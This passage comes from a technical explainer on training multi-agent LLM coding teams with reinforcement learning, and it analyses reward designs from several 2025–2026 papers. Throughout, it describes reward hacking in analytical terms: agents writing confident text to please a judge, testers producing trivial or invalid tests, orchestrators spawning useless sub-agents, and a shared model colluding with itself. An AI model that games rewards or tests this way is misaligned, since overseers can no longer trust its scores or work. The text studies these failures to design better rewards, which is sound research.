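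Having a judge read each message takes much less compute, but the agents can learn to write for the judge. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, a reviewer can't raise its total credit this way, because the judge divides a fixed amount, but it can still learn the wrong habits. Suppose the reviewer has 0.3 to divide among three equally useful messages, and the judge labels one +1 because it sounds confident and gives the others 0. With λ at ½, the confident message earns 0.20 and the others 0.05 each, so training favours the confident style. Once every message sounds confident, all three earn 0.10 again and the labels no longer carry any information.

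Yang and colleagues also allow for judges that execute code, such as unit tests and checks on database queries. Persuasive wording can't change such a judge's verdict, as long as the agents can't edit the tests. These judges work well for patches, but they can't test a plan or a review comment until the coder has acted on it, and the result then depends on the coder too.

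## What goes wrong between a planner and the agents that carry out its plan?

The hidden tests can evaluate a plan only through the patch that a coder writes from it, so the same plan may get a reward of 1 with one coder and 0 with another. For example, an instruction to reuse the existing date parser works only if the coder can find the parser. The trainer therefore has to either guess how good a plan is or have other agents carry it out and attribute some of the result to the planner.

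An orchestrator, which also decides how many agents to start and what each should do, has the same problem. In one workflow that *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) covers, three workers write candidate solutions from the orchestrator's plan and a synthesizer writes the final answer, so the result depends on their work as well as on the plan.

### What to reward a planner for

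The quickest option is to have another language model read the plan and score it, which also keeps the coder's luck out of the score. But a plan can read well and still be impossible to carry out as written. Suppose one plan covers every edge case under neat headings but relies on a helper function that the program doesn't have, while another names the right function in three lines. If a judge gives them 0.9 and 0.6, and the coder passes the tests 30% of the time with the first and 70% with the second, GRPO on the judge's scores trains the planner to favor the first plan, even though the second works more often. Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-Code*, give this kind of mismatch as a reason for not training their planner on a reward model's scores. They also avoid training on a stored collection of plans, because those plans may not suit the current planner and coder.

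Rewarding the planner for the hidden-test result avoids the mismatch but adds noise from the coder's errors. Suppose the coder passes the tests 60% of the time with plan A and 40% with plan B. If it writes one patch from each plan, A scores higher 36% of the time, B scores higher 16% of the time, and otherwise they tie. With five patches from each, A has the higher average 63% of the time and B 17%. The extra patches mostly break ties in A's favor, so correct rankings go from about twice as common as wrong ones to nearly four times as common, but the coder has to write five times as much code.

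An orchestrator can also earn reward for speed or parallel work. If a repair needs changes to two unrelated files, assigning each file to a different coder saves time. But if the reward rises with the number of agents working, the orchestrator can also earn more by splitting a five-line fix among five coders, even though this saves no time.

According to Zhang, orchestration rewards target speed-up from parallel work, correctness of the split and quality of aggregation. If two coders are repairing a bug, a correct split could mean that their assignments cover the whole bug, and good aggregation could mean that their patches still work once combined. Of the 51 entries with a reward label in Zhang's survey, 7 use an orchestration reward. Zhang also divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results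 and when to stop. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. A reward for the final result trains it only indirectly, and if extra rounds carry no penalty, the repair team has little incentive to stop early.

### Training a planner through its coder

CoRe-Code trains a planner and a coder with separate weights, one after the other. The planner describes a program's inputs and outputs, its sequence of steps, its branches and its loops. In the first stage the coder stays frozen. The planner writes N plans for the same problem, and the coder writes M programs from each. The reward for plan i is

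rᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ σ(pᵢⱼ) + (1/M) Σⱼ σ(−Tᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the share of the problem's tests that program j passes, Tᵢⱼ is its estimated time complexity, and σ is an S-shaped function that squashes each value. GRPO then compares the N plans with each other. All of them went to the same coder, so a coder that is weak on every plan lowers the average too and doesn't count against any particular plan.

The first term depends on a ground-truth check, but the second is less safe. It rewards low complexity whether or not the program works, so a plan that leads to fast but wrong code can outscore one that leads to slow, correct code. For example, a plan that gets 0.4 for tests and 0.8 for speed beats one that gets 0.6 and 0.5, by 1.2 to 1.1. According to the paper's appendix, a predictor estimates the complexity from the program and the plan together, and the reward increases with the predictor's confidence.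 A planner could therefore learn to raise its reward by describing its algorithm as fast, though nothing in the results shows that this happened.

With a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the programs' average runtime fell by 4 to 8% on each of four benchmarks compared with the untrained model. This compares the whole system with a single agent, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the speed term. Timeouts became less common on two benchmarks and more common on the other two.

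### A coder that ignores the plan

In the second stage, the trained planner stays fixed. It writes one plan per problem, the coder writes several programs from that plan, and each program is rewarded for the tests it passes. A program that passes every test also gets a bonus for using little memory, and the bonus is largest for the program in the group that uses the least. The reward formula has no term for following the plan, although Dou and colleagues say that the coder is rewarded for translating it faithfully. A coder that ignores the plan and solves the problem itself therefore gets the same reward for an equally good program.

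The coder is sometimes right to ignore the plan. If the planner names the wrong file, a bonus for following the plan would teach the coder to edit that file anyway, whereas a reward for passing tests lets it use only the parts of the plan that help. Ignoring the plan is riskier when both agents are learning. Once the coder passes at the same rate whatever the planner writes, plans differ in score only by luck, so the planner gets no useful training signal. CoRe-Code avoids this because the planner finishes training before the coder starts, although the coder can still learn to solve tasks without needing the plan.

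To measure how much the other agents help, Dou and colleagues define the collaboration gain:

CG = 1 − P(coder alone) / P(coder with the other agents)

where P is the average pass rate. If a coder passes 40% of tests alone and 50% with a plan, the gain is 0.2. If the plan lowers its pass rate to 32%, the gain is −0.25. Some earlier systems that rely only on prompting have negative gains. On problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, the untrained coding model passed 13.4% of tests alone and 13.1% with Reflexion, a method in which the model comments on its failed attempts before trying again.

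For all three models in the study, the gain from plans rose while the planner trained, which Dou and colleagues interpret as improving coordination. But the coder was frozen at that stage, so its pass rate without plans was constant, and the gain could rise only if its pass rate with plans rose. The curves show that the plans became more useful to that coder, which is what the planner was rewarded for. They don't show whether the coder still used the plans after its own training.

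The ablations, all with the 7-billion-parameter coding model, separate the two stages:

| Problems solved at the first attempt | LiveBench | MBPP | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder alone, untrained | 32.8% | 67.7% | 21.3% | 6.2% |
| Coder alone, trained with GRPO | 34.5% | 73.4% | 24.5% | 9.1% |
| Planner and coder, untrained | 33.9% | 68.5% | 22.6% | 8.9% |
| Only the coder trained | 35.3% | 71.3% | 25.4% | 10.2% |
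| Only the planner trained | 36.7% | 72.9% | 26.7% | 9.7% |
| Both trained | 37.7% | 73.9% | 27.4% | 11.7% |

Training only the coder improves the untrained pair's score by an average of 2.1 points across the four benchmarks. Training only the planner adds 3.0 points and training both adds 4.2, so training the planner alone gives most of the gain. The full system beats a single coder trained with GRPO by 2.3 points on average, but by only 0.5 on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. On CodeContests, another single-model method, CodeRL+, scores higher than the full system, at 28.5%.

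The ablations don't test the trained coder without a plan. If it did almost as well alone, the second stage mainly taught it to code. They also don't include a planner and coder trained simultaneously, so they don't show whether taking turns was better.

### Rewarding an orchestrator for parallel work

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes what can happen when an orchestrator learns to use many sub-agents. Its reward has three terms:

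r = λ₁ · r(parallel) + λ₂ · r(finish) + r(performance)

The last term scores the result of the whole task. The first rewards starting sub-agents and is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything itself. Suppose the orchestrator succeeds 60% of the time alone but only 50% when it delegates, because it still splits tasks badly. With practice, it could reach 80% by delegating, but a reward for success alone would lead it to stop delegating before then. This is a local optimum like those in the climbing game. A bonus of 0.2 raises the average reward for delegating from 0.5 to 0.7, above the 0.6 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps delegating.

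That bonus creates a problem Moonshot calls spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task meaningfully. The second term counters this by rewarding sub-agents that finish their subtasks, though an orchestrator could still collect that reward by handing out trivial ones. Both weights fall to zero during training, so neither trick increases the reward by the end. In the example, an orchestrator that has reached 80% keeps delegating after the bonus disappears. One that is still at 50% because its tasks don't divide well goes back to working alone once the bonus drops below 0.1. Removing the bonus before delegation has become worthwhile can bring serial collapse back.

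Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps in a run. For each stage, this count is the orchestrator's own steps, usually one, plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If a task needs 20 steps of work and the orchestrator splits it into parts of 10, 6 and 4, the stage takes 11 critical steps. Splitting it into parts of 7, 7 and 6 reduces the count to 8. Adding a fourth sub-agent that repeats five steps of another sub-agent's work leaves the count at 8, so the measure neither rewards nor penalises useless agents, even though they use tokens. The training tasks include broad searches and long documents that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel.

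On broad searches, the swarm reached an answer up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its score for finding the right items, which penalises both missing and wrong ones, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. These figures compare the finished swarm with one agent, so they don't show how much each reward term contributed.

Only the orchestrator learns in this setup. The sub-agents are frozen copies of the model from earlier in its training, and the orchestrator treats their outputs as observations, like the results of a tool call. Moonshot freezes them to avoid unstable training and the difficulty, described earlier, of crediting individual agents for a shared result. To save computation, the orchestrator trains first with small sub-agents and later with larger ones.

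### Separate models or one model in two roles

Two studies of web research train both the planner and the agents that carry out the work. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces M-GRPO, in which a main agent and a search agent have separate weights. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces MATPO, which uses one model for both roles, with different prompts.

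| | Hong and colleagues | Mo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Separate, both starting from a 30-billion-parameter model | Shared, one 14-billion-parameter model |
| Planner's reward | 0.9 for a correct answer, 0.1 for format | 0.9 for a correct answer, 0.1 for valid tool calls by both roles |
| Worker's reward | 0.4 for the planner's correct answer, 0.5 for a judge's score, 0.1 for format | None of its own; it receives the planner's advantage |

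The weights in the search agent's reward determine whether good work earns more than a correct final answer when only one of them occurs. If its format is valid, the search agent earns 0.6 when the judge gives its work full marks but the main agent answers incorrectly, and 0.5 when its work is worthless but the main agent answers correctly. Swapping the 0.4 weight on the final answer with the 0.5 weight on the judge's score would reverse that order. Hong and colleagues call the balance crucial. They think too much weight on the final answer makes the updates noisy, while too much on the judge's score lets the search agent improve in ways that don't help the team. Their ablations don't test other weights.

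The main agent may call the search agent once in one run and six times in another. M-GRPO brings every run to eight calls by duplicating some at random or dropping the excess. A call from a run with two calls appears four times on average, while one from a run with eight calls appears once. This gives extra weight to calls in short runs, much as ReMA's division by the number of turns did. M-GRPO also compares all the calls for a question even though they had different subtasks, so a search agent can get a positive advantage for ordinary work on an easy subtask.

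MATPO avoids the judge by copying the planner's advantage to every worker in the same run. This takes little extra computation, but SHARP, which credits each worker separately, did somewhat better in *Who Deserves the Reward?*. This suggests that copying loses some useful information.

MATPO was more accurate than a single agent trained with GRPO on three benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 32.16% to 42.60% on the text questions of GAIA, a test for general assistants, from 30.14% to 33.00% on WebWalkerQA, and from 56.22% to 63.64% on FRAMES, an average gain of about 7 points. The GAIA subset has only 103 questions, so the largest gain is about 11 more correct answers. On GAIA and FRAMES, the single agent got worse after 120 training steps, while MATPO kept improving. Mo and colleagues think this is because a planner can order another search when the first returns nothing or noise.

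They also found failures in how the agents pass work to each other. In some runs the planner noticed a mistake in a worker's report but dropped its objection and continued in the wrong direction. The report reached the planner formatted as a user's message, which Mo and colleagues suspect made the planner more inclined to comply. In the repair team, a coder might likewise accept a wrong comment from the reviewer because it looks like an instruction. Changing the message format might help more here than changing the reward.

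Mo and colleagues also recommend repeating the user's original question to the worker, which otherwise sees only its subtask. A coder, for example, would read the bug report as well as the plan, so that it could tell when the plan doesn't address the reported bug. The evidence for this recommendation is not entirely clear, because the paper labels one of the two curves it compares as a single-agent run.

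The two studies can't settle whether separate or shared weights are better, because they use different models, training data and rewards. Mo and colleagues chose a single model partly to save resources.

### Freezing one side or training both

Freezing the coder while the planner trains removes the non-stationarity described earlier. It also simplifies credit assignment, because only the planner's weights can change, but the coder's errors still add noise.

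Like Moonshot, *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) trains a supervisor, using GRPO, while its sub-agents keep their original weights. Freezing the other agents also makes it easy to improve one role in an existing team. Dou and colleagues did this with MapCoder, a system of four agents that retrieve examples, plan, code and debug. Training only the retrieval agent raised the average first-attempt success rate on the same four benchmarks from 33.8% to 36.1%, and training only the debugging agent raised it to 36.0%.

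The trainer can also freeze the main model and train its helper. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes s3, a system that trains a search agent to supply documents to a frozen model. The search agent's reward is the frozen model's accuracy with those documents minus its accuracy with the results of a basic search. This is a difference reward with the basic search as the default. If the model would have answered correctly with the basic search, the search agent gets no reward for a correct answer and loses a point if its documents mislead the model.

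When one agent is frozen while the other trains, the two can't keep adapting to each other. A planner that trains with a weak coder learns to spell out every line, and may keep doing so after the coder has improved. In CoRe-Code, the planner adapts to the untrained coder, the coder then adapts to the planner, and the planner isn't trained again. Suppose the untrained coder has a pass rate of 60% with detailed plans and 50% with brief ones, but training with detailed plans would raise the first figure to 70%, and training with brief plans would raise the second to 80%. The planner learns to write detailed plans, the coder trains with those, and the team stops at 70%. Training both at once makes 80% possible but doesn't guarantee it, since detailed plans still score better early in training.

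Hong and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They first trained both agents on simple questions, mainly to teach them the answer format, then either froze the search agent or kept training it on harder questions. Training both agents gave better results throughout on GAIA, WebWalkerQA and XBench-DeepSearch. It also earned the highest training reward, followed by freezing the search agent and then by using a single agent. So freezing did hurt performance here, at least when a judge was available to give the search agent its own signal.

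But this result doesn't show that the agents adapted to each other. Further training on harder questions may have made the search agent better at searching, which would help any main agent. Pairing the trained search agent with the main agent that had practised with the frozen one would help show which explanation is right. If that pair did as well as the two agents that trained together, the team could have gained as much by training the search agent separately.

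## What do a coder and a tester learn from opposed rewards?

Unlike a plan, which can be judged only after a coder has worked from it, a test can run as soon as the tester writes it. A unit test gives a program an input and specifies the output it should return. In the repair team, a tester could check each patch this way before the hidden tests run. The obvious way to train the pair is to reward the coder when its program passes and the tester when the program fails.

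If a single model writes both the code and the tests, and earns reward whenever the code passes, the easiest way to earn it is to write trivial tests that almost any program passes, such as checking that a sorting function leaves an empty list empty. A separate tester that earns reward whenever the code fails can instead write invalid tests, which specify a wrong output, such as [2, 1] as the result of sorting [2, 1]. Every correct program fails that test. If the trainer screens out invalid tests, the tester can still write impossible ones, which are correct but beyond the coder's current ability. Every program then fails and gets the same reward, so GRPO has no signal for training the coder.

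*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares rewards for a tester that reads a problem and a buggy program, then writes one test. One version earned reward for stating the right output and, separately, for finding an input that the buggy program handles wrongly. Another earned reward only when a single test did both. The first version found a revealing input 62.6% of the time but stated the right output for only 44.7% of its tests. The second found a revealing input 47.5% of the time and stated the right output for 67.7% of its tests. With either reward, about 30% of tests were correct and also caught the bug. Inputs that break programs tend to be unusual, and the tester also has trouble working out the right output for them.

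### Code-A1 step by step

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) train a coder and a tester with separate weights. For each question, the coder writes eight programs. The tester reads each program and writes eight suites of five tests for it. The trainer runs every test input through a reference solution and discards duplicates and inputs that cause an error. If only a test's expected output is wrong, the trainer replaces it with the reference solution's output and keeps the test.

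The program next runs on these new tests and on old ones from the Mistake Book, a store of tests that earlier programs for the same question failed. A test's count rises each time a program fails it and falls each time one passes it, and the test is removed from the book when its count reaches zero.

Let h be the program's pass rate on the old tests, n its pass rate on the new ones, and v the share of new tests that were valid as the tester wrote them. The rewards are

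R(coder) = ½(h + n)

R(tester) = αv + (1 − α) · ½(h − n + 1)

where α sets how much validity counts compared with difficulty. The coder's n is an average over all the suites for its program, while the tester's n is for one suite. If a question has no old failures yet, the coder earns n and the tester's difficulty term becomes 1 − n.

With α at 0.5, suppose the program passes 80% of the old tests and 50% of the new ones, and 80% of the new tests are valid. The coder earns (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65. The tester's difficulty term is (0.8 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.65, so it earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.725. The other rows show what happens if every suite for the program has the same character:

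| New tests | Valid (v) | Pass rate on new tests (n) | Coder's reward | Tester's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 80% | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| Harder, equally valid | 80% | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.775 |
| Trivial | 100% | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Hard inputs, mostly wrong outputs | 20% | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.525 |

A trivial test suite earns the tester almost as much as the one in the example, so the incentive to find bugs is fairly weak at this setting.

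The old tests also affect the tester less than the formula suggests. All the suites that GRPO compares have the same h, so it cancels out, even though Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty term as a reward for writing tests that are harder than the old ones. The only remaining effect comes from the factor of ½, which makes validity count twice as much as difficulty once a question has old failures. For the coder, h does matter, because its eight programs face different new tests and share only the old ones.

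### How much the tester added

The comparison covers three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Self-play here means one model in both roles, whose tester reads only the question. The scores are average accuracies over three coding benchmarks:

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21% | 60.84% | 68.35% |
| Fixed tests | 56.23% | 65.14% | 70.37% |
| Self-play | 55.88% | 64.67% | 70.39% |
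| Code-A1 | 56.95% | 66.15% | 70.72% |

Code-A1 scored highest at every size, but it beat fixed tests by at most about one point, and by only 0.35 at the largest size. The paper calls the fixed tests human-annotated, but the title of the dataset's own paper calls the dataset synthetic. Matching these tests is useful, but it may not be the same as matching tests that people wrote.

The tester improved too. Its overall score multiplies the share of its tests that are valid by the share of deliberately planted bugs they catch. At 7 billion parameters, Code-A1's tester scored 19.74, compared with 19.52 for self-play and 14.60 for a tester trained only on example tests. Code-A1's tester wrote more valid tests than self-play at every model size, but it caught fewer planted bugs when it could write five tests. The lower bug count is surprising because this tester had practised attacking particular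 programs.

One case does show the intended behaviour. The task was to find all the unique triplets of numbers in a list that add up to a target. The coder's first solution passed the fixed tests and the untrained tester's tests, but it could report the same triplet more than once. After training, the tester exposed the bug by writing inputs full of repeated numbers, such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1].

Wang and colleagues also varied α with the smallest model. The even split worked best for both agents. With α at 0, the tester earned nothing for stating correct outputs, and its behaviour became erratic. Its overall score fell from 7.14 to 3.94, close to the untrained model's 3.63. With α at 1, the tester settled on trivial tests, which inflated the coder's rewards but didn't help it learn much.

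In another variant, the tester wrote only the inputs, and the reference solution supplied the outputs. The tester's score fell to 2.43, but the coder's average fell only from 56.95% to 56.59%. The paper argues that having to predict the output keeps the tester from writing impossible tests, because it has to solve each case itself. The small change in the coder's average is weak evidence for that claim.

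### Rewarding tests that separate right code from wrong

The trainer can reward a tester only for failing incorrect programs, rather than for any failure. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CURE that does this. One model plays both roles and writes 16 programs and 16 tests per problem. CURE needs trusted tests but no reference solution. A program counts as correct if it passes all the trusted tests, and the coder earns reward only for passing them.

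If every correct program passes a generated test, the test earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. If even one correct program fails the test, it loses a point for each wrong program that passes. Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. A test that those 6 and 3 of the 10 wrong ones pass earns 7. If one of the correct programs had failed it, the test would have earned −3. A trivial test that every program passes earns 0, and so does an invalid test that every program fails.

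When CURE's reward was replaced by one point for each test that all the correct programs passed, wrong programs passed valid tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward. They passed invalid tests 14.7% of the time, compared with 9.1% under the full reward. The full method raised the accuracy of one-shot code by an average of 5.3 percentage points over the untrained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and the share of generated tests that were correct by 37.8 points.

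Nunez and Najafirad (2026) call the drift towards trivial tests "permissiveness collapse" in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*. Their system, CoVer, also uses one model for both roles and rewards the coder with its pass rate on trusted tests. The tester's reward is the mutual information between which programs pass its test and how each program scores on the trusted tests, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The reward is zero unless better programs tend to pass and worse ones tend to fail.

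Suppose two programs pass 6 of 7 trusted tests and two others pass 2 of 7. A new test earns 1 bit if the better pair passes it and the worse pair fails. It earns about 0.31 bits if only one of the worse pair fails, and 0 if all four programs pass. A test that only the worse pair passes is just as informative as one that only the better pair passes, but it earns 0 because it ranks the worse programs above the better ones. CoVer uses partial scores because hardly any program passes every trusted test early in training. If programs counted only as right or wrong, the tester would have nothing to learn from at that stage.

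This measure treats different scores as unrelated categories, a weakness the paper doesn't address. Suppose four programs pass 7, 5, 3 and 1 of the trusted tests. A new test that only the first and third programs pass also earns a full bit, even though the second program is better than the third. With only 16 programs and many possible scores, the reward can easily overrate such tests.

CoVer also removes tests that repeat an input or give the same pattern of passes and failures as another test. Its average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 30.18% to 35.94% at 7 billion parameters and from 35.82% to 42.90% at 14 billion. The smaller model's ablations show how much of this came from the tester:

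| Training, 7-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.18% |
| Coder only | 33.51% |
| Tester earns 1 if all correct programs pass, otherwise 0 | 33.91% |
| Full reward, redundant tests kept | 34.27% |
| Full reward, but programs count only as right or wrong | 34.75% |
| Full CoVer | 35.94% |

More than half of the gain came from training the coder alone on trusted tests. Training a tester with the reward that invites trivial tests still worked slightly better than having no tester. Trivial tests probably did little harm because the coder never earned reward from them.

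CoVer also scored higher than CURE, by 1.4 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.8 at 14 billion. But the figures for CURE match those in its own paper, which used a different number of problems than the CoVer study on two of the five benchmarks. When Nunez and Najafirad repeated their training, the results differed by 0.61 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.35 at 14 billion. Code-A1's leads at 7 billion parameters are smaller than 0.61 points, so they could easily be due to chance.

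### Opposed rewards as a curriculum

A coder learns less from a fixed set of tests once it passes most of them, as does a tester from a fixed set of bugs once it catches most of them. Opposed rewards could keep the difficulty rising for both. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) tests this directly with UTRL, which trains two 4-billion-parameter models in turn.

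UTRL's tester reads only the problem and writes a whole test suite. A reference solution screens out the invalid tests, and the tester earns reward for the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one valid test. If 4 of 6 programs fail, this reward is 0.667. The tester also earns reward for the share of its tests that are valid. If the suite has fewer tests than a set minimum, the trainer divides by that minimum instead of the suite's size. With a minimum of ten, a suite of one trivial but valid test earns 0.1 instead of 1. The coder's reward is its pass rate on the valid tests.

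In the first round, the tester's reward for catching faulty programs levelled off at 0.626. The coder then trained against those tests, and when the tester resumed training, its reward had fallen to 0.375. Further training raised it only to 0.447, but the tests had become better at picking the best of 32 programs, which is an independent measure of their quality. An agent's reward in opposed training depends on its opponent's strength, so reward alone doesn't measure the agent's progress. A third round brought no notable increase in the tester's reward, so the curriculum lasted about two rounds. Lee and colleagues suspect that a larger tester could keep improving for longer.

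The coder solved 15.3% of new problems at the first attempt, compared with 15.9% for the same model trained on trusted tests. The model stayed below 12% when GPT-4o wrote the tests used as the reward.

The tester's opponent doesn't have to learn. In *ATGen*, Li and colleagues sample programs from a fixed model, GPT-4o-mini, and keep those that pass the tester's current test but fail a trusted test suite. As the tester improves, the surviving bugs get harder to find. A 7-billion-parameter tester wrote correct, bug-revealing tests 14.4% of the time before training, 34.0% after training on a fixed set of bugs, and 37.0% with the harder bugs, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. When the limit on samples in the search for programs that fool the tester rose from 10 to 30, the tester found revealing inputs slightly more often, but the share of its tests with correct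 outputs fell from 74.1% to 70.7%.

Code-A1's results also suggest that a live opponent adds little. Wang and colleagues used the trained tester to write a fixed set of tests, then trained a fresh 1.5-billion-parameter coder on them. It averaged 56.75%, only 0.2 points below the coder trained against the live tester. Replaying old failures seems to have mattered more, because the coder's average fell to 55.78% without the Mistake Book. The book could help on only two of the three training passes through the questions, since it was empty on the first.

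A curriculum can also start too hard. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got almost no reward for a long time if its tests had to be both valid and able to expose a bug from the start of training. Their method, TCS, first rewards any valid test that isn't copied from the problem. Once about three-quarters of the tests are valid, it rewards only those that also make a given wrong program fail.

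### Do separate models prevent collusion?

Wang and colleagues present separate weights as the reason Code-A1 can safely show the code to its tester. They argue that a single model would collude with itself, writing trivial tests because the reward for passing code makes up for the penalty for weak tests. Their experiments don't test this. At 1.5 billion parameters, the paper has results for three of the four possible combinations:

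| | Tester sees the program | Tester sees only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 56.95% | 55.00% |
| One shared model | Not tested | 55.88% |

Showing the program to a separate tester raised the coder's average by almost two points. When the tester couldn't see the program, the shared model did slightly better than separate ones. This comparison is inexact, because the self-play version runs every program for a question against the same tests. Still, the table shows no benefit from separation alone, and Wang and colleagues didn't run the case in which they expect collusion.

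The argument also depends on how the trainer uses the rewards. If it compares tests only with other tests, and programs only with other programs, a trivial test gets a low advantage even if the same weights wrote the program. The coder's reward can make up for that only if the trainer partly credits it to the test, for example by adding the two rewards together. Separate weights don't prevent trivial tests if both agents get more reward when the code passes, as with the coder and reviewer that both gained from accepting everything. Sharing weights could still spread a habit from one role to the other, but the rewards probably matter more.

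The systems also differ in where the coder's reward comes from and what checks the tests:

| System | Weights | Tester sees the program | Coder's reward comes from | What checks the tests in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | Separate | Yes | Generated tests | Reference solution |
| UTRL | Separate | No | Generated tests | Reference solution |
| ATGen | Separate, coder frozen | Yes | None | Reference solution |
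| TCS | Shared | Yes | Trusted tests | Reference solution |
| CURE | Shared | No | Trusted tests | Trusted tests, through the programs they label |
| CoVer | Shared | No | Trusted tests | Trusted tests, through the programs they score |

TCS comes closest to being a counterexample, because its single model reads its own programs and still learns to write useful tests. Training raised the share of TACO problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved at the first attempt from 14.36% to 24.09%. When the model used its own tests to choose among 16 programs, it solved 18.67% before training and 35.35% after. But the TCS coder earns reward only from trusted tests, so the model gains nothing by making its own tests easy.

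Code-A1's reference solution doesn't stop the tester from writing trivial tests, because those tests are valid. It does prevent another kind of collusion, in which the tester gives the program's actual output as the expected output. None of these studies ran the comparison needed to show what using separate models for the coder and tester adds. That comparison would train shared and separate models, each with and without the reference check. In every case, the tester would see the program and the coder would earn reward from the generated tests.

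### Where no reference solution exists

Once trained, a tester can work without a reference solution. The repair team could train its tester on old bugs with known fixes and then use it on new ones. TCS likewise chooses among 16 programs using only the generated tests.

Training a coder without trusted answers is harder, but some evidence suggests it can work if the tester is already good. Wang and colleagues (2025) used a 4-billion-parameter tester, trained with CURE, to write tests for training a different 14-billion-parameter coder. After 150 steps, the coder had improved about as much as with training on trusted tests. However, the tester had already learned from trusted tests, and it stayed frozen, so the two models couldn't drift towards each other's mistakes. Over a longer run, the coder might also learn which bugs this tester misses. Li and colleagues trained a smaller coder on ATGen's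 tests and got better results than with tests from two other models, but that comparison didn't include trusted tests.

Much less is known about a coder and a tester that both learn without trusted answers. *Code-A1* lists its need for reference solutions as a limitation and suggests using agreement among several programs instead. That works only if the programs make different mistakes. Suppose 10 of 16 programs misread a bug report in the same way and the other 6 are correct. If a test is based on the same misreading, the 10 pass it and the 6 fail, so a majority vote marks the test as valid and the correct programs as wrong. Training then reinforces the misreading in both agents. Nunez and Najafirad leave a version of CoVer without trusted tests to future work, and say it would have to solve both such shared errors and permissiveness collapse.

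Tests can also record what a program already does, which requires no reference solution. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of TestGen-LLM, which builds on a program's existing tests and preserves its observed behaviour. For the repair team, such tests would catch a patch that breaks something else, but they could also record the bug itself as correct behaviour.

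## What does a reviewer learn from the reward it is given?

A review comment, unlike a test, changes nothing until the coder acts on it. The trainer can therefore reward the repair team's reviewer either for what the coder does next or for verdicts that prove correct. Either reward can produce a bad reviewer, though both sound reasonable.

Many papers on this subject call the reviewer a critic. This kind of critic writes comments that another agent reads, unlike the critics described earlier, which only predict future reward.

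### Rewarding the reviewer for the revision

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained reviewers for maths problems. An author model answers a question, the reviewer judges the answer and comments on it, and the author writes a revised answer. Only the reviewer learns. The author has already practised following comments and stays frozen. Xi and colleagues tried three rewards for the reviewer, all based on whether the original and revised answers were correct:

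| Original answer → revised answer | Refinement reward | Change reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The refinement and change rewards made the reviewer too conservative. The author changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but the reviewer hardly improved at getting wrong answers corrected. The correction reward made the reviewer too aggressive, so the author corrected more wrong answers but kept changing right ones to wrong ones. Each reward made the reviewer better at judging either right or wrong answers, and worse at judging the other kind.

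Xi and colleagues suggest that these rewards focus on helpful comments and don't account for the verdict. The table suggests a more specific cause. For any given original answer, all three rewards are higher when the revision is right, so they are aligned in the sense defined earlier. But that definition only covers comparisons between two actions in the same situation. A reviewer that can't tell whether the original answer is right has to average over both situations, so the sizes of the rewards also matter. Under the correction reward, the reviewer loses 0.2 for spoiling a right answer and gains 1 for repairing a wrong one.

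Suppose two-thirds of the answers are right, which is about what the smaller author managed on grade-school maths. Asking for changes spoils a right answer 30% of the time and repairs a wrong one 40% of the time. A reviewer that can't tell them apart and always asks for changes gains ⅓ × 0.4 = 0.13 per answer and loses ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.20 under the first two rewards, so it learns to leave answers alone. Under the correction reward it loses only 0.04, so it learns to ask for changes. (GRPO would cancel this difference if it compared only reviews of the same answer, because dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant factor.)

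A reviewer that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones does best by leaving answers alone, but these rewards do little to teach it the difference. If the author can repair only one in five of the wrong answers that the reviewer correctly flags, the other four correct verdicts earn nothing.

### Training the verdict first

*Critique-RL* therefore trains the reviewer in two stages. In the first, the reviewer receives 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever the author does afterwards. In the second, it receives the refinement reward plus 0.2 times the verdict reward, with a penalty for drifting from the model produced by the first stage.

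The results below are for 7-billion-parameter models. The third row uses only the refinement reward, with the method of an earlier system called CTRL:

| Reviewer | MATH, final answers right | MATH, verdicts right | GSM8K, final answers right | GSM8K, verdicts right | AQuA, final answers right | AQuA, verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
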